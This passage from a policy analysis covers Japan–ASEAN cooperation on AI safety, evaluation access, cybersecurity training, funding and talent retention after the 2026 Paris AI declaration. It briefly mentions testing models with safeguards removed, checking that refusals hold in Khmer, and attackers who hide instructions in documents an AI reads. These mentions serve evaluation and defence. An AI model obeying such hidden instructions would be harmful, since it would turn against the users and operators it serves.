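About 50 people took part in Paris and online, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of the main AI companies. French President Emmanuel Macron's three priorities were independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*.

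The meeting produced a declaration, which the French presidency published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) and the Canadian government as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak.

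Japan apparently did not sign the closing document, although Takaichi called for better regulation of AI. Ziegler (2026) reports this in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, written for the German-language site Sumikai. Jiji covered her remarks without mentioning the document, so the claim that Japan did not sign rests on one news outlet and is uncertain.

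Ziegler's headline goes further and says she did not agree to international rules. "Rules" is too strong for this text. The Dutch government filed its copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as a "diplomatic statement", and the declaration opens by reaffirming a shared interest in safe AI. Japan may have stayed out to save its commitments for its own summit or to keep attention on the Hiroshima process, but these are guesses, and other reasons are possible.

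If the report is right, Japan asked ASEAN to join a partnership on AI safety eight days after declining to sign a general declaration in Paris on the same subject. This is a little awkward, but the two decisions are compatible, because Japan can test models with Singapore or Thailand without having signed the declaration.

### Can countries test models they did not build?

No ASEAN country develops models that compete with the best from the United States or China. ASEAN testers therefore have to work with systems built by others, and what they can learn depends on their access to those systems.

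| Access | What testers can do | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account | Ask questions in any language and grade the answers | Anything before release; changes the company makes later |
| Downloaded weights | Repeat a test exactly, examine the model, see how retraining alters it | The strongest models that companies keep private |
| An agreement with the developer | Test before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off | Whatever the agreement excludes |

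An ordinary account is enough for the kind of test described above, and it costs little. Suppose Cambodian testers gave a model 600 prompts eight times each and the answers averaged 1,000 tokens. At ten dollars per million tokens, the 4,800 answers would cost about 48 dollars. If two people each spent two minutes on every answer, grading would take 320 hours and cost 5,440 dollars at 17 dollars an hour, the rate Chomphooyod and colleagues paid their native speakers. Grading would cost over a hundred times as much as access to the model, and far more people who can judge the Khmer live in Cambodia than in San Francisco.

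An ordinary account is much less useful for studying the most dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Testers need scientific specialists, tight security and, ideally, a version of the model without the usual safeguards, which can hide what it is able to do. American and British institutes have made agreements with leading developers for access to models before release. A small country would struggle to get the same terms, and companies have good reason to limit how many people handle a model without safeguards.

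Cambodia's government gains little by repeating a biology test that another institute has already done well on an AI model, so it may not need to run one. It gains more by checking that the model refuses the same requests in Khmer as in English, which the other institute probably hasn't done.

This division of labour works only if the countries with access share what they find. The Paris declaration supports sharing, since its signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Macron's proposals on public assessments and faster alerts would most help countries without access. But institutes often withhold details to protect a company's secrets or avoid helping attackers, so a ministry in Vientiane might learn that a model had passed a test but not what the test covered.

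The remaining difficulty is getting a company to act on a bad result. Cambodia has fewer than 20 million people, and a developer could ignore its complaint with little consequence. ASEAN has nearly 700 million, so a finding that its governments published together would be harder to dismiss, especially if they also made a good result in the local language a condition for selling AI to ministries, schools and hospitals. The Joint Statement allows these steps but doesn't require them. Governments would have to agree to publish results that might embarrass a supplier they depend on or reflect badly on a model built in one of their own countries.

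## Who will be trained, and who pays?

Japan and ASEAN promised to train young AI developers, officials who write AI rules, and cybersecurity staff. Only the cybersecurity staff have a well-established programme, at a centre in Bangkok. Japan plans to add AI courses there in June 2027 but did not say what they would cost when it announced them. The ministers in Hanoi set aside no money for AI developers.

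The Joint Statement covers all three groups in one paragraph. In the Work Plan 2026, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications adds that Japan will help young developers "while utilizing existing assets", which probably means through institutions that already exist. The ministry names no course, university or number of places for them. It also offers workshops for internet providers and help with data governance, both closer to its usual work.

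The three groups need different kinds of training. An official drafting an AI law could learn a lot from a week of comparing other countries' rules, while a security officer has to practise responding to attacks. A developer adapting a language model needs months of work with real data, ideally beside someone who has done it before.

### The cybersecurity centre in Bangkok

The ASEAN-Japan Cybersecurity Capacity Building Centre opened in September 2018, a year after telecommunications ministers agreed to set it up. A Thai government agency for electronic transactions ran the training, and the Japan-ASEAN Integration Fund (JAIF), which Japan finances, paid for it. In August 2025 the centre moved into new premises inside Thailand's National Cyber Security Agency, according to 日本時事新聞.

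The centre's main course is CYDER, an exercise that Japan's research institute NICT developed for people who run computer systems in ministries, power companies and similar organisations. Participants respond to a simulated attack. In a ransomware attack, for instance, where criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, staff have to find the infected machines, disconnect them without destroying evidence, decide whom to warn and restore the files from backups. MIC supplied new ransomware material for the centre's 38th technical course, a five-day event in August 2025.

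The centre also holds the Cyber SEA Game, a contest in which young people solve security puzzles in teams. JAIF's *Digital Economy* profiles Chuen Yang Beh, who was 17 when his Singaporean team won in 2020. He said he had little previous training and learned a great deal in a short time. But he first had to pass a competitive national test open to anyone under 30, so the contest probably selected for existing talent as much as it taught new skills.

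The centre originally aimed to expand the region's cybersecurity workforce to more than 700 people over four years, according to JAIF's *ASEAN's Cyber Initiatives*. Nearly 900 people took part in its exercises and contests between 2018 and 2023. By August 2025, more than 2,000 specialists had attended its events.

These figures measure attendance. Many participants already worked in the field, so the workforce did not grow by 2,000, and the totals do not show whether anyone later handled an attack better. The average is about 290 people a year, or fewer than 30 for each member country. That would make a real difference to the government of Laos but hardly any to Indonesia, which has more than 280 million people.

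### Adding AI in 2027

Japan's aid agency, JICA, took over from JAIF, and its current project runs from March 2023 to February 2027. According to Cybil Portal's *Project for Enhancing ASEAN-Japan Capacity Building Program for Cybersecurity*, the project serves officials, operators of critical infrastructure, and the regulators and providers of trusted digital services, such as electronic signatures. Other governments, including the Dutch and Swiss, have helped with courses and activities.

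JICA argued in its advance evaluation of the project (*事業事前評価表*) that developing countries had become more vulnerable by expanding their digital services during the pandemic. JICA does not teach the courses itself. In a 2023 call for bids (*企画競争説明書*), it invited private consultants to run the regular training from financial year 2024 through financial year 2026, which ends in March 2027.

The next phase would last four years, provisionally from June 2027 to May 2031. Japan would keep the cybersecurity exercises and youth contests and add training in AI security, AI development and AI governance. AI security includes protecting an AI system from manipulation, for example by an attacker who hides instructions in a document the system reads. Small companies and start-ups could take part alongside officials and infrastructure operators. It is the only project in the Work Plan 2026 that would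 offer something to all three groups.

Both Japan and ASEAN have to approve it. The table follows the schedule that MIC gave the ministers in January 2026.

| Step | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Japan outlines the project to ASEAN's digital ministers and senior officials | January 2026 |
| Senior officials receive the proposal, and ASEAN's Committee of Permanent Representatives approves it | During 2026, apparently around June |
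| The digital ministers hear that ASEAN has adopted the project | January 2027 |
| The parties conclude the agreement documents | February 2027 (tentative) |
| The project starts | June 2027 (tentative) |

The committee consists of the member states' ambassadors to ASEAN in Jakarta. Neither Japan nor ASEAN seems to have announced the committee's approval by early December 2026. The official summary of their October cybersecurity meeting listed no new projects, 日本時事新聞 reported. This is only weak evidence of a delay, because such approvals rarely make the news and the October meeting had no formal role in the process. The ministers' meeting in Brunei in January 2027 should settle the question.

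Even if everything goes to plan, Japanese aid will lapse from March through May 2027. The centre could stay open because a Thai agency houses it and other governments contribute courses, but it might have to find trainers again.

A bigger risk to the AI courses comes from within Japan's government. MIC outlined the project, but JICA, which answers to the Foreign Ministry, has been paying for the centre. In January 2026 MIC had not begun coordinating with the other ministries and agencies. They could easily agree to continue the popular cybersecurity exercises and cut the AI courses to save money.

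### Researchers, telecommunications officials and students

Researchers have a separate network, ASEAN IVO, which NICT and 23 institutes and universities in the region founded in February 2015 for joint research on information technology. By December 2025 it had 107 members and had run 52 projects, starting four to eight each year. Members propose projects at an annual forum, reviewers choose among the proposals, and the teams visit each other and test their ideas in the field.

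This is good training because the researchers have to make something work, but the network started only five projects in the 2025 financial year. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists farming, disaster prevention and health among the subjects, but not language technology. A Cambodian or Lao university could still propose collecting speech recordings in clinics, for example, and its chances would be better in 2026, when the network plans to favour Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar.

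Officials can also train through the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, an intergovernmental organisation. Japan makes extra payments to it for courses on broadband, cybersecurity and planning networks for poorly connected areas. Some of the courses are held in Japan. They are open to the whole Asia-Pacific region, so ASEAN countries get only some of the places. MIC does not list AI among the subjects, so an official who has to write AI rules would learn more from the Friends Group's seminars, or from the Bangkok centre if its AI governance course goes ahead.

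Scholarships may do more for developers, because a degree gives them years of training instead of days. At the Manila summit in November 2026, ASEAN leaders praised Japan's government scholarships and its Sakura Science Program, which brings young people to Japan for short scientific visits, 日本時事新聞 reported. JAIF also pays for master's degrees at a graduate school of public policy in Tokyo, according to JAIF's *The 28th ASEAN-Japan Summit* (2025). Japan did not create any of these programmes for AI, although a student could use a scholarship to study it.

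### What happened to the 100,000 specialists?

Kishida promised to train 100,000 AI and semiconductor specialists over five years, and half of that time had passed by the end of November 2026. At a steady pace, about 50,000 people would have been trained by then, but Japan does not appear to have published a running total. The Work Plan 2026 does not mention the target.

The Bangkok centre has received only 2% as many people in its whole history as the target of 100,000. Most of the rest would have to come from company training, university courses and scholarships. Whether Japan reaches the target will also depend on which training it counts, because a one-day seminar and a doctorate can each add one person to the total.

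Japan had made a similar promise before. In November 2018, Shinzo Abe said Japan would train 80,000 industrial workers in ASEAN over five years, partly in AI and other digital fields. That period ended in 2023, but a public breakdown of what those people learned is hard to find, so the earlier pledge helps little in judging whether the later one is realistic.

Training can reach large numbers of people if it is basic. AI Ready ASEAN, a literacy programme that the ASEAN Foundation runs with money from Google's charitable arm, has reached more than 11 million people, 2.3 million of them in the Philippines, according to Gadgets Magazine's *AI READY ASEAN REACHES 11 MILLION PEOPLE AND LAUNCHES ITS NEXT PHASE* (2026). Its next phase is for about 1.7 million students and runs to the end of 2028. Learning to use a chatbot sensibly doesn't teach someone to build one, but the programme leaves Japan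 little reason to spend its own limited money on introductory courses.

### Where the money comes from

Several funds pay for the cooperation, and the smallest is the one most closely tied to the digital ministers, the ASEAN-Japan ICT Fund. MIC started it in 2009 and has contributed every year, for a total of 2.1 million dollars, or roughly 124,000 dollars a year. The fund's recent projects include a symposium on Open RAN, a study of the data that self-driving cars need and a workshop for teams that respond to cyberattacks, none of which was mainly about AI.

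JAIF is far larger. Japan set it up in 2006 and announced another 100 million dollars for it in 2023. JAIF's account of the October 2025 summit lists the work the fund supports: disaster relief, a planned public health centre, youth exchanges, the master's degrees in Tokyo and tourism promotion at Expo 2025 in Osaka. The Co-Creation Initiative is not on the list. Nothing seems to prevent ASEAN countries from proposing an AI project to the fund, which paid for the cybersecurity centre for years.

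Japan's economy ministry, METI, also supports training through AMEICC, a committee that links it with ASEAN's economic ministers. AMEICC administers a subsidy for training in ASEAN in skills for the green and digital transformations ("GX/DX"). Its *Draft of Subsidy Grant Regulations (3rd call)* (2025) sets the terms. AI training might qualify, but the programme is not specifically for AI.

South Korea has given clearer costs for its work. Its ASEAN Cyber Shield project received $9.8 million over three years, according to Lim's *Internet Promotion Agency Launches Korea-ASEAN Cooperation Project 'ASEAN Cyber Shield'*. In September 2026, South Korea also began a $25.6 million project for a national cybersecurity centre in the Philippines, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT, South Korea start $25.6-M national cybersecurity center project* (2026).

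For language models, the best comparison in the region is Singapore's national programme, which funds Sea-Lion and related research. Singapore announced S$70 million (about US$52 million) for it in December 2023. Japan is spending much more on its domestic model. Chen puts the first year's funding at 387.3 billion yen.

| Programme | Amount in US dollars | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN-Japan ICT Fund, all contributions | 2.1 million | 2009 to January 2026 |
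| South Korea's ASEAN Cyber Shield | 9.8 million | Three years from 2023 |
| South Korea's centre in the Philippines | 25.6 million | From September 2026 |
| Singapore's language-model programme | About 52 million | Announced in December 2023 |
| Japan's domestic model, first year | About 2.4 billion | Financial year 2026 |

Japan's total contributions to the ICT Fund equal about 4% of the cost of Singapore's programme. This understates Japan's support, because most of its money for cybersecurity training went through JAIF and JICA. Adapting a model to Khmer would also cost much less than Singapore's programme, which funds research on several languages and on speech.

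Even the ICT Fund could afford the computing, since its average yearly income would cover two training runs like the one for the larger Sea-Lion v4.8, at about 50,000 dollars each. Salaries would cost more. If Japan paid ten Cambodian developers 20,000 dollars a year for two years, the total would be 400,000 dollars, or more than three years of the fund's income, not including the cost of buying and checking text. A serious programme for young developers would therefore need money from JAIF, JICA or a ministry's main budget. As far as is known, none of them had set aside money for one by early December 2026.

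### Do short courses work?

In *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (2017), David McKenzie of the World Bank reviewed job-training experiments and found that for every 100 people offered vocational training, only two or three got a job they would not have got anyway. Most of those programmes were for unemployed people, however, whereas the Bangkok centre mainly trains people who already have jobs.

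A study of cybersecurity training was also discouraging. Grant Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7% less often than untrained ones. But this training consisted of brief lessons for ordinary staff. A five-day exercise for people whose job is to respond to attacks should work better, and a hospital or ministry needs only a few such people.

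Japan could cheaply test how well its courses work. When a course has more suitable applicants than places, the centre could choose participants by lottery, then give the same simulated attack to those who took the course and those who missed out six months later. If the trained group contained the attack in two hours on average and the other group took three, officials would have much better evidence of the course's value than an attendance figure. For AI governance courses, the test could be to find the gaps in a draft law.

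Short courses are least suitable for developers. Singapore's AI apprenticeship takes nine months, and its apprentices spend most of that time building a system for a real organisation. Japan could follow this example by making training part of the Khmer model project. Young Cambodians would work with experienced engineers to clean the text, train the model and test it. Cambodia would then have both a model and people able to maintain it. However, a project team might have room for only ten or twenty people, which would be much less impressive to announce than 100,000.

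### Will the people they train stay?

A developer who learns to adapt language models in Phnom Penh can earn several times as much in Singapore or Tokyo. Such departures matter more in AI than in many professions because the teams are so small. If a Khmer project had five specialists and two left, the work could stop. A developer who moved to Singapore would also still be in ASEAN, so the regional total of trained people could be high while Cambodia and Laos had hardly any.

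Emigration can nevertheless encourage more people to learn a skill. In *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital* (2024), Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides found that when the United States made more visas available to foreign nurses, nine more nurses qualified in the Philippines for each one who left. Young Filipinos enrolled because they hoped to go abroad, private nursing schools expanded to take them, and most of the new nurses stayed.

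AI developers in Cambodia might not follow the same pattern as nurses in the Philippines. The Philippines had hundreds of nursing schools that could grow quickly, whereas Cambodia has few teachers who know how to train a language model, and they may be the first to receive job offers from abroad. The nursing result supports expanding university courses more than it supports running a small elite programme.

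Some governments require scholarship holders to come home and work for several years. This keeps people in the country for a while, but it can deter the best applicants and leave a skilled developer in an office with nothing useful to do. Interesting local work at decent pay would probably persuade more developers to stay. Japan can also require every project to publish its text collection, code and instructions, so that when someone leaves, a successor doesn't have to start again.

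Officials are less likely to emigrate, because knowledge of Cambodian administrative law, for example, is of little use in Tokyo. But they do change posts, and if a ministry sends only one person on an AI course, that person may have moved to unrelated work, such as postal services, a year later. Sending two or three people from the same office would be a simple precaution.

### Whom would job matching serve?

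The Co-Creation Initiative's item on skills includes "job matching related to AI development and adoption". The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan does not specify whose jobs it means or which country they are in. The digital ministers did not include job matching in their Joint Statement.

Japan has an obvious interest in job matching. In 2019 METI forecast a shortage of 160,000 to 790,000 information technology workers by 2030, depending on how fast demand grew. AI that writes software may have made those figures too high, but Japan's population is still shrinking and its employers already rely on workers from Southeast Asia. In October 2024 they had about 2.3 million foreign workers, a quarter of them from Viet Nam. If job matching mainly moved young developers to Tokyo, Japan would be using development policy to recruit workers who are scarce in its partner countries.

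The item could also benefit ASEAN. Many of the Japanese companies already in the region could use AI staff in Bangkok or Jakarta. A Thai graduate who found such a job would stay in Thailand and might later start a company there. Even a few years in Japan can help if the graduate returns with experience and contacts. Tan and Koga, writing in Fulcrum, say one purpose of the Initiative is to cultivate local talent, and jobs in the region fit that purpose better than jobs in Japan.

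Both kinds of matching will probably happen, since the Foreign Ministry's wording allows either and Japanese companies need staff at home and abroad. ASEAN governments could protect their interests by asking Japan to open its job fairs to local employers and to publish how many people it places in each country. If most of the jobs were in Japan, these governments would have good reason to ask Japan to pay for training replacements for the workers who leave.
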